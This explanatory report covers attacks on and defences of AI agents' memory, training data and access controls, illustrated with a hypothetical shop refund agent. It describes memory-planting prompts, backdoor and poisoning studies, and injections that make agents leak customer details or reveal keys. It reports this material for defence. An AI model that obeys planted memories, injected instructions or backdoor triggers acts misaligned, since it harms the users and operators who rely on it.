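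Businesses already try to put entries into the memories of people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported on website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations.

Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons is advertised as a way to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

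This is good evidence that companies are trying it, but Microsoft did not measure any effect on users. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after clicking a button is hypothetical. Microsoft says the prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The count of 50 also leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in email.

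Laboratory results suggest that such an entry could work if an assistant saved it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial promotions were among the easiest false memories to plant, and GPT-5.5 followed a planted rule to recommend a credit card in all ten tests by Gadgil and colleagues. But those tests used fictional users, and the rule bluntly ordered the assistant to recommend the card in every answer about finance.

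The buttons also give an outsider some of the advantage that the attacker had in the OpenClaw study. A filled-in request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so a defence that treats emails and web pages as untrusted may let it through. Microsoft advises users to check where the buttons link to, look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests that companies search their email for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search would find the prompts in Microsoft's report, but a company that makes such buttons could easily word its prompts differently.

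### Rules for saving and screening at recall

A defence can act when the agent saves an entry or when it recalls one. AM-Sentry, which Torres and colleagues built to stop GhostWriter, does both. A language model scores each proposed memory, and fixed rules then determine whether the agent saves it. The researchers tested three sets of rules, from lenient to strict.

The middle set uses two formulas, with every score between 0 and 1:

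usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction from such an email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the system rejects it. But contact details have a type score of 0.1. If the same email gives a new address for a colleague, the vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Even with a trust score of 0, an address that looks essential has a usefulness of 0.6, so the system saves it. These rules can stop an outsider's instructions, but they let through the false address in GhostWriter's example. In the tests with GPT-5.4-mini, they still admitted at least 71% of the false entries.

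Under the strict set of rules, the model judges more directly whether an entry could cause harm, and rejects it outright if it could. The rules also require a check for contradictions with other memories, and a second model looks for signs that the email manipulated the first. With three of the four models, this reduced the share of false entries saved to an average of 15%. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, couldn't apply the rules reliably and saved 77%.

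AM-Sentry's second part screens memories as the agent recalls them. It drops those that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain orders or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Together with the strict rules, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to below 12% for three models and to 20% for Llama. Agents with the full defence answered questions about a simulated working week almost as well as those without it, typically scoring 0.01 to 0.04 lower on a 0-to-1 accuracy scale.

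That loss looks tiny next to the one in the OpenClaw study, where file protection stopped nearly all legitimate writes, but the two are hard to compare because Torres and colleagues measured correct answers and Wang and colleagues counted saved entries. AM-Sentry could reject many genuine notes without scoring lower if none of the test questions depended on them. Judging entries one by one still seems more practical than holding every change for approval, if the judge is a capable model.

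The attackers in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry, so it would probably do worse against someone trying to get around it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this effect on another defence. They used automatic optimisation to write system-prompt instructions that warned models against saving memories from outside documents. With Kimi-K2.6, the instructions reduced the share of false preferences and beliefs saved from 95% to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% when the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence. With Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed at zero even after the attack adapted.

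Other defences look for entries that differ from the rest. One, A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning behind related memories and flags any that disagree with the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works when an attacker plants only a few false entries but fails when the memory is flooded with false entries that agree with each other, because they then become the majority. Defences that take a vote among retrieved documents have the same weakness.

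A system can also attach a cryptographic signature to each entry to prove which program wrote it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't prove the entry is true, and that a hijacked plugin with permission to write can sign false entries. An attack by email doesn't require hijacking a program. The refund agent itself reads the message and saves the note about Maya, so the note has a valid signature.

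The shop could instead let the agent remember that Maya prefers email, where a mistake does little harm, but require it to look up approvals and refund rules in records that only staff can change. A false note about photographs would then not affect whether she gets a refund. None of these studies tested this approach, and it would be harder to apply to a personal agent like OpenClaw, which people use largely because it learns their routines.

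## What happens when an agent's training data are altered?

Altered training data can affect a model long after someone deletes the data, because training changes the model's weights and deleting the examples doesn't undo those changes. A false page in the refund agent's policies, by contrast, matters only while a search can retrieve it, so removing the page usually ends the problem.

A simple model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and should end near 1. Each training example moves the weight halfway towards its answer, so two correct examples take it to 0.5 and then 0.75. If someone inserts an example with the answer −1 between them, the weight goes to 0.5, then −0.25, then 0.375. Deleting the bad example from the file leaves the weight at 0.375. More correct examples would bring it closer to 1, but in a real model they may barely change the altered behaviour if they never involve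 the situation in which it appears.

### From customer conversations to the next model

The shop could fine-tune the refund agent's next model on logged conversations that ended well, on answers that staff have corrected, and on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each source gives somebody a way to influence the model. A fraudster who got an undeserved refund looks like a satisfied customer in the log, so the shop might pick that conversation as a good example. A customer can give the agent a thumbs-up for skipping the photograph. An employee or contractor who corrects answers has the most control, because he can write the approved answer.

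The shop may also download a dataset or ready-trained model that someone else has altered. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how either can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

Some alterations make a model worse at everything. If someone shuffled the approved answers among thousands of refund cases, the new agent would probably do badly in the shop's ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose 100 training conversations mention a yellow teapot, and the approved reply in each ends with a remark about the weather. The trained agent might then mention the weather whenever a customer writes about a yellow teapot, but otherwise behave normally. The shop's tests would miss this unless one of them included a yellow teapot.

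### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger models take more poisoned text to compromise. Researchers had assumed they do, because they thought an attacker had to control a certain share of the training text, and larger models train on more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a made-up keyword and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the keyword.

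They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each of the n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. An increase of 50 after the keyword meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required the same share at every size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

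Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach, and measured it before any of the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, not producing enough of it.

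In one of its own experiments, the team tested a more harmful behaviour by fine-tuning an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But the poison was added during fine-tuning, the last stage of training, so no later training could weaken its effect.

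An attacker who can reach only the initial training text seems to need far more poisoned data to make an agent act harmfully. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. About 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text, were poisoned. They looked like ordinary texts, such as notes on a software change, and stated the trigger and the command as fact.

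The backdoor remained after three rounds of clean training. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests. A request counted if at least one of 32 tries succeeded, so single tries could have succeeded as little as 8% of the time on average. When the trigger was a string of rare symbols, the figure was 10.5%. Another model, trained with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare symbols, produced the command for 1.4% of requests. Making models produce gibberish took a tenth as many documents and worked much more reliably. Hu and colleagues didn't test the file-path trigger with as few as 2,500 documents. They also found that larger models were more vulnerable, so the much larger models in commercial use could be even more vulnerable.

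### Poisoning the data used to fine-tune agents

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and a few dozen examples can determine whether an attack works. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents on records of another agent's actions, including about 4,000 customer service records from a simulated shop. In the poisoned records, a trigger appeared in the result of an ordinary tool call, and the agent then sent a customer's private details to an outside server.

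The researchers also tried poisoning the records without access to the dataset. The attacker controlled one tool used by the larger agent that produced the records, and put a prompt injection in the tool's results. The larger agent obeyed, and its actions went into the training set as examples for the smaller agent to copy. The smaller agent followed the same injection in 17% of tests before training and in all of them afterwards.

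*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires only an ordinary user's access. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one. The researchers simulated these ratings using false claims about invented animals, mixed them with ordinary ratings, and trained a model on the result.

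| Study | Altered examples | Attack success | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer-service records | 40, 80 or 100, with about 4,000 clean ones | 0%, 1% and 97% | About the same as after clean training |
| Boisvert and colleagues, records made with a poisoned tool | 200 of about 4,000 | 100% | Completed 44% of tasks, up from 23% before training |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web-browsing records | 454, about 1% of the set | 99% | About the same as after clean training |
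| Hillel and colleagues, user ratings | 200 of 2,000 | Chose the false claim 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5% | General-knowledge score about the same |

The poisoned records taught the agent both its job and the backdoor, so an operator looking only at completed tasks would have concluded that they were good training data. Some backdoors are easier to notice. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to visit the attacker's site instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

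The result for user ratings comes from multiple-choice questions, and the effect was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It then mostly gave the true answer, and even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. The attack was much more effective at reinforcing a bad practice the model already followed. With 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of its answers to programming tasks turned off a security check. A few hundred dishonest ratings might therefore make the refund agent more likely to skip the photograph without teaching it that the shop's policy had changed.

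Other attacks needed a much larger share of poisoned examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated an older attack on small agent models. The attack always worked with 156 poisoned and 156 clean examples, but was much weaker with 31 poisoned and 156 clean ones. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tested a backdoor in coding agents on tasks unlike those in the training set. The backdoor never worked when up to 10% of the examples were poisoned, but worked 84% to 95% of the time when half were. The customer-service agent faced new tasks from the same simulated shop it had trained on, which may be why 2.5% was enough. So no single limit on poisoned examples is safe for every dataset.

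### Can a person spot the problem by reading the examples?

Someone reading the training data carefully could spot some of these attacks. The successful examples in *Kerkoporta* included written reasoning that mentioned the trigger and the action that should follow. Without this reasoning, success on unfamiliar tasks fell to 1% or less. A reader would also have a fair chance of noticing a customer-service record in which private details go to an unknown server, but might have to look through as many as 4,000 records to find it.

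Reading the training data does not reveal subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then had the teacher write lists of numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The lists contained no names or French, yet the student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. The researchers also trained the student on the probabilities the teacher had given to other likely tokens, so it learned from more than the visible numbers.

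The effect largely requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. A likely reason is that the teacher's special training moved its weights in a certain direction, and a student with the same starting weights moves in a similar direction when it learns to imitate the teacher's numbers. In a model with different weights, the same adjustments have a different effect. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But a trait sometimes passes between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), another copy of Qwen named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers after training on number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama model that had never named the cat did so in a few percent of its answers after training on the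 same lists.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. In their tests it appeared when they trained a small adapter and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when it was given its training system prompt, but in only 13% without a system prompt. That was close to the 9% for an untrained model.

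This is less reassuring for the shop than for someone who trains a different model in a different setting. If the shop trains an adapter on the refund agent's own logs, the teacher and student probably share a base model and a system prompt. A backdoor in this year's agent could then pass to next year's through conversations that look proper. Nobody has tested this with customer-service logs, and the transfer might be weak.

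A model can pick up a hidden preference from its training data even when each text is faithful to its source. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that loved a certain animal to paraphrase unrelated sentences, then strictly filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training a student model on the rest still raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a related effect can cross between different families of models. They saw nothing wrong with the training examples, but didn't formally test whether other people would.

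### Provenance, filters, trigger tests and retraining

A shop that records who wrote each example and which model produced it can remove everything from a dishonest contractor or a compromised agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that such provenance records make a dataset's history clearer but don't establish that the resulting model behaves safely. In the poisoned-tool experiment, an accurate record would have shown that the operator's own agent produced the bad examples.

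Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four safety models could filter out poisoned customer-service records. The best caught 7.8% of them but also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer-service records normally contain names, addresses and card numbers. On the records made with the poisoned tool, the best caught 20.8%. That would have left 158 of the 200 bad records, and 100 had been enough for a 97% success rate. A filter would have had to catch 160 to leave only 40, the number at which the attack failed. Filters did better on the web-browsing records, where one caught 69% of those containing the injection and flagged no clean ones, but that still left more than enough for a working backdoor. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filtering model had a full description of the attack.

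The operator can look for triggers by trying unusual inputs and watching for strange behaviour, but a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word sequences, which is too many to test. Microsoft looks for signs that narrow the search. A trigger tends to make the model's output much less random, because one continuation becomes almost certain. Backdoored models also process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and they tend to repeat parts of their poisoned training data, which could reveal the trigger. Some of these checks need access to the model's internal calculations, which a shop that rents its model normally doesn't have.

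A detector can also be useless because it raises too many false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues tested one that looked for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. It caught every attack on the customer-service agent but also flagged 97% of tasks that involved no attack.

More training on clean examples often leaves a backdoor in place. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored customer-service agent on up to 5,000 clean examples, and attack success stayed above 90%. Half of that agent's original examples had been poisoned, so a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples might fade faster. But another agent, with only 5% poisoned examples, kept its backdoor after further training that rewarded completed tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, and attack success stayed at almost 100%. The agent could leak the customer's details and still finish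 the task, so the reward didn't discourage the leak.

Starting again from the original model is more reliable if that model is clean and the shop has kept a clean version of its dataset. The shop should also leave out conversations written by the backdoored agent, even harmless-looking ones, because of subliminal learning. Retraining an adapter on 4,000 examples is fairly cheap, but repeating a large model's initial training can cost many millions of dollars. Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee clean training data, so they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run.

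### A slower attack than editing a prompt

A change to the refund agent's system prompt affects the next request, and a false memory takes effect the next time the agent recalls it. An attacker who alters training data has to do so before training begins, then wait weeks or months for the new model. The attack works only if the shop selects the attacker's examples for training, the model learns from them, and the trigger appears in a later conversation.

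An attacker with only a customer's access would also find it hard to get enough conversations into the training data. If the shop picked 4,000 training conversations at random from a year's 52,000, he would need about 1,300 conversations to get 100 into the set. He would need fewer if the shop picked only highly rated conversations, since he could rate his own. He would still have to get the agent to behave badly in each one, because he can't write its replies.

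The delay matters less to an insider. A contractor who altered the training data before leaving in March could affect a model that the shop trains in June, after he has lost access. Restoring every prompt, memory and document from a backup would not remove the backdoor, and an investigator would find no instruction in any file.

### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

The cases cited as real training-data poisoning don't show that an attacker has planted a backdoor in a deployed agent. The most specific case concerns Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. According to Lakera, a security company, typing one X user's handle was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Lakera thinks this probably happened because Grok had trained on many posts containing prompts for getting around such safeguards. This is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it, and the people who wrote the posts may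 not have been trying to influence Grok's training.

The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in false data and backdoors for large models. The entry's summary is AI-generated and describes misinformation and market disruption only in general terms. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who hope to make the models useless, but this is evidence only of their intent. In the Mercor breach, the intruder downloaded data, but Mercor did not report that he changed any.

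The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attackers aren't trying, because a backdoored agent works normally until the trigger appears. Even then, its operator might see only one odd answer and assume it was an ordinary mistake.

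## Who should be able to read and change an agent's data?

Each person or program should have only the access its task requires, a rule known as least privilege. For example, the refund agent needs to read Maya's order to refund her kettle, but it doesn't need to read other customers' orders at that moment or be able to raise its own refund limit. The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to an employee, because an agent works for many people at once and anyone who writes to it can influence how it uses its access.

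### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder said on X that an AI had written all of its code. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors. Within minutes they found a database key in the code the site sends to every visitor's browser, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosting service built on the PostgreSQL database. Supabase designs some of its keys to be public, so publishing the key was not a mistake in itself. Such a key only identifies the project, and a feature called row-level security determines which rows of each table the key's holder may read or change. Moltbook had not set up row-level security, so anyone with the key could read and change everything.

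Wiz found that Moltbook had exposed about 4.75 million records. They included login tokens for 1.5 million agents, which belonged to only about 17,000 people. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Wiz also found 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI's services in plain text. Anyone who copied those keys could have used OpenAI's services at the users' expense.

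The repair took several rounds.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports that the table of agents and their tokens is open |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
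| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

Posts stayed open to changes for 75 minutes after the first fix. Everyone is supposed to be able to read them, so a check of read access alone would have missed the problem. Wiz discovered it by rewriting a post. An attacker could have used the same access to show a prompt injection to thousands of agents. After the third fix, Wiz tried to restore the post's original text and couldn't, which is small but direct evidence that the new rule worked.

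Wiz doesn't report any malicious use of the database. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so Wiz was not the only outsider who could have got in.

### A row-level policy for the refund agent

Row-level security lets a database's owner define policies that control which rows a user can access. The refund agent's notes could have these two policies, written in PostgreSQL's own language:

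```
CREATE POLICY read_notes ON notes FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = current_customer());

CREATE POLICY edit_notes ON notes FOR UPDATE
  USING (customer_id = current_customer() AND kind = 'preference')
  WITH CHECK (customer_id = current_customer() AND kind = 'preference');
```

SELECT means reading and UPDATE means changing. The shop would write current_customer() itself, as a small function that returns the logged-in customer's number. Under the first policy, a request for every note in the table returns only Maya's notes while she is logged in.

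In the second policy, USING tests a row before the change and WITH CHECK tests it afterwards. The agent can change "prefers email" to "prefers phone", but it can't rewrite a note that records an approval, turn a preference into an approval, or move a note to another customer.

Even good policies have no effect until someone turns on row-level security for the table. Some database accounts, normally including the table's owner, bypass the policies, so a program that connects through one of them gets every row. The customer number also has to come from the login. If the model could supply it, someone might open customer 4471's notes by claiming to be that customer in a message.

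Because reading and writing have separate rules, the shop has to test them separately. A tester logged in as Maya should try to read another customer's note, then try to add, change and delete one. Five kinds of user, six stores and four operations make 120 combinations, which a program can try after every change to the database. The program should get its list of tables from the database, since a list kept by hand might miss some, as Moltbook's first fixes did.

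### An access table for the shop

This is one reasonable way to divide access to the refund agent's data.

| Who | Configuration | Memory | Documents and embeddings | Credentials | Logs | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | None | Read and correct their own notes | Read public policies | None | Read their own conversations | None |
| The running agent | Read | Read the current customer's notes, save preferences | Search what that customer may see | Use through a tool, without seeing them | None, because the program around the model writes the log | None |
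| Developers | Propose changes | Invented test notes only | Propose changes | Test keys only | Read with personal details removed | Read and propose examples |
| Administrators | Approve changes that others propose | Correct or delete notes when a customer asks | Approve changes | Issue and cancel keys | Read | Approve examples |
| Suppliers | None | None | Submit manuals for approval | None | None | Submit examples for approval |

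Administrators can't approve their own proposals, so a thief who steals one administrator's account can't change the system prompt with that account alone. The company that runs the model is an exception to the suppliers' row in the table, because it receives every context. Limiting what the agent reads also limits what a thief could find at that company.

The running agent can read its configuration but not change it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised operators to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. If the £100 refund limit is fixed, an attacker whose email fools the agent once can gain at most £100. If the agent can edit the limit, the same email can make it raise the limit to £1,000 for every customer,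 and the new limit stays in force after the conversation ends. This protection causes some delay, because a member of staff has to act whenever the agent needs a new tool.

Banning the agent from saving memories would reduce its usefulness more. Maya would have to repeat her preferences each time, and the agent would forget any promise it hadn't recorded elsewhere. The loss is even larger for a personal agent. In the test of file protection in OpenClaw, the protection blocked nearly all legitimate updates. Letting the refund agent save preferences but not approvals keeps much of the benefit of memory.

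### Filtering a search before or after it runs

The shop's collection contains public policies alongside supplier contracts and guides to detecting fraud. A search on Maya's behalf should return only documents she may read, an approach called permission-aware retrieval. The database can apply her permissions before it looks for the closest matches, or the program can remove forbidden documents from the results afterwards.

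Filtering afterwards is easier to add to an existing system, but it can leave the agent with nothing. Suppose Maya asks why the shop turned down her claim, and the five closest chunks all come from the fraud guides. The program removes all five, even though a public policy that answers her question ranked sixth. If she may read a share p of the chunks near her question, and each chunk's permission is independent of the others, the chance that none of the k results survives is

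(1 − p)ᵏ

If a user may read 10% of the chunks in a database, and permissions are unrelated to the search topic, the chance that the user may read none of the first five results is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Fetching 50 results instead of five reduces that chance to about 0.5%. But permissions usually follow subject matter, so a question about fraud may return 50 internal chunks that the user isn't allowed to read.

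Filtering after retrieval also lets text the user isn't allowed to see leave the database. A second model may re-rank that text, or the program may log it, before the filter removes it. Giving the model everything and instructing it not to reveal internal documents would be worse, since a prompt injection could then extract them.

Filtering first avoids both problems, because the search never considers a document that Maya can't read. It can be slower, though, because skipping distant groups of vectors saves less time when the few permitted documents are scattered among many forbidden ones. Each chunk also needs its document's permissions, which somebody has to keep up to date.

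Cyber Security News summarises advice from OWASP as "Authorize Before Retrieval", with access checks before the system generates embeddings. The system also has to check current permissions at each search, because permissions can change after the embeddings are made. For example, an employee who was allowed to read contracts in January but changed jobs in June could still retrieve them if the system relied on January's permissions.

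### An agent that uses its access for the wrong person

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program that uses its own permission to do something for a user that the user isn't allowed to do. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a folder that held the computer company's billing records. A user without access to those records gave the billing file's name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

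The refund agent could make the same error without any break-in. Another customer, Tom, writes that he is collecting a parcel for Maya and needs her current address. Tom can't look up Maya's orders, but the agent can look up every order and might give him the address. The six agencies describe an invented case with larger stakes. An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

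One remedy is to limit the agent to what both it and the requester may do:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the actions that appear in both sets. The agent may read all orders and Tom may read only his own, so the agent can read only Tom's orders while it works for him.

This rule is too strict for refunds. Customers may not issue them, so the agent couldn't either. The shop has to give the agent a narrow power that the customer lacks. The payment tool could allow refunds only on the logged-in customer's orders, up to £100 and to the original card. Tom could still talk the agent into refunding his own undamaged kettle, but he couldn't get a refund on Maya's order.

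The overlap rule offers little protection for a personal agent. Its owner may read all his own email and move his own money, so the overlap includes everything. When a stranger's email contains a prompt injection, the agent follows the stranger's instructions using the owner's permissions. For the rule to help, the agent would have to treat the stranger as the requester. That requires tracing each action to the text that led to it, which a language model can't do reliably.

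Permissions also have to be current. In another of the agencies' invented examples, a support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up. An attacker who later takes over its scheduling software relies on that earlier check to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking each request as it arrives and separating agents with different jobs.

The agencies and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) also propose that an agent prove what software it is running. The Coalition would give each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts such as the signature of its code and model, and check that identity at every critical operation. This would expose an altered program, but an agent with a rewritten system prompt or a false memory would still pass unless the signature also covered those data. The shop could sign its system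 prompt, which seldom changes, but signing the agent's memory would be harder because it changes every day.

### Keys that the model never sees

A model can't disclose a key that is never in its context. When the refund agent decides to refund £40, the model only has to write the amount and the order number, and a separate program can add the key. A prompt injection might still get the agent to request a bad refund, but it can't get the agent to print the key, which is what METR's agent did when an attacker asked for its key.

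Having another program add the key works only if the agent can't get the key some other way. An agent that can open files or run commands on its own computer may find the key there. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, notes that operators often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, text files and logs. The program that adds the key should therefore run under a different account or on a different machine from the agent.

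The post also recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire soon and allow only certain actions. The attacker ran up $28,600 a day on METR's stolen key, so a token that expired after an hour would have limited the loss from each theft to about $1,200. The attacker could have asked the agent for another token, but only during the few days its control page was open.

A narrow scope would have helped against the thief who tried each key within ten seconds of stealing it, whereas expiry alone wouldn't have. If a token permits one refund of £40, on one order, to the card that paid for it, a thief who copies it can do little except issue the refund the shop had already decided to give.

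NIST would also give each agent its own credentials instead of its user's password. When an agent logs in as an employee, the records can't show whether the agent or the employee deleted a file. Consumers are harder to protect, since an online shop can't control which passwords people give their personal agents. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords until a safer method is just as easy.

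### Separate stores and labelled writes

Giving each customer a separate store with its own key makes a forgotten ownership check less damaging. In MemLeak, an ownership check worked as well as separate stores, but if a programmer leaves the check out of a shared store, every customer's notes may be exposed, much as at Moltbook. With separate stores, the programmer would have to connect to the wrong one to cause a leak.

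Separating the accounts' data would prevent the refund agent from detecting that six accounts claim refunds to one delivery address. The shop could run that check in a separate program that reads addresses from all the data stores and gives the agent only a warning.

Each entry can carry a label recording who wrote it, when, and from what source. The program around the model should add the label, since a model misled by a false email might label its own note as the shop's policy. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the cyber security agency CISA, the FBI and partners in three other countries, recommends a signed record that people can add to but not alter. Whoever revises the data would sign the revision.

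Labels should also carry over when the agent combines sources. Suppose the shop gives its own records a trust level of 3 and customers' emails a level of 1. A note based on both should get the lower of the two:

trust(note) = min(3, 1) = 1

The payment tool could then skip the photograph only on the basis of information labeled 3 or higher. For secrecy the rule is reversed, and the note should be as restricted as its most private source. The NSA guidance similarly advises operators to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. Both rules tend to make labels stricter over time. An agent that reads customers' emails all day will write mostly low-trust, restricted notes, and staff will have to review some of them before they are useful.

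### Encryption at rest

Encryption at rest means storing data on disk in a form that nobody can read without a key. The NSA guidance recommends AES-256, a standard method with about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try. Encryption protects the refund agent's notes on a stolen disk or a discarded computer if the key was stored elsewhere.

Disk encryption doesn't stop an attacker who enters through the running application, because the database decrypts Maya's notes for any request that comes through the agent's account. It would have made no difference at Moltbook, where every visitor's request went to a running database. It also doesn't help much against an infostealer on a laptop, since the disk is unlocked while the laptop's owner is logged in.

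The shop can protect its most sensitive notes further by encrypting them separately and keeping the key with another service, so that a thief who copies the whole database can't read them. An intruder who controls the agent's program can still ask the service to decrypt notes, but the service can limit how many it decrypts per hour. A limit of 50 is well above what 1,000 conversations a week require, and at that rate the intruder would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to read 50,000 notes. Encrypting the embeddings would protect the search index too, but it would slow searches.

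### How much of the official advice has been tested?

The three sets of guidance agree on most of these measures but differ in scope. The NSA's guidance focuses on datasets, especially those used for training, and applies to an agent's memory mainly by extension. The six agencies' guidance deals with agents directly and is more cautious, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. A £40 refund may be low-risk, but a shop that followed this advice strictly wouldn't let the agent keep a note that Maya is staying with her sister, because that information is sensitive.

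SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's list for language-model applications, updated in August (OWASP, 2026), has entries for excessive agency (an agent being able to do more than it should), hidden context exposure, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. A companion list for agents has an entry on the poisoning of memory and context. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said the updated applications list was the first edition to compare experts' rankings with a large body of incidents, and that the two matched most clearly on excessive agency. They matched less well on prompt injection, which stayed in first place despite relatively few recorded incidents. Incident counts can help an operator decide which problem to work on, but they don't measure how well a remedy works.

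The six agencies give no test results for their recommendations. They write that current methods of evaluating agents' security can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. The evidence for individual measures varies a good deal.

| Measure | Who recommends it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check access to each record | NSA, six agencies, OWASP | Measured in MemLeak, with synthetic users; the new write rule at Moltbook also blocked Wiz's next edit |
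| Ask a person to approve risky steps | Six agencies, OWASP | Measured for OpenClaw's files, where it held up most malicious writes but also most legitimate ones |
| Label data with its source | NSA | Measured only as one part of AM-Sentry, with mixed results |
| Use short-lived, narrow credentials | Six agencies, NIST | Indirect, from thefts of long-lived keys |
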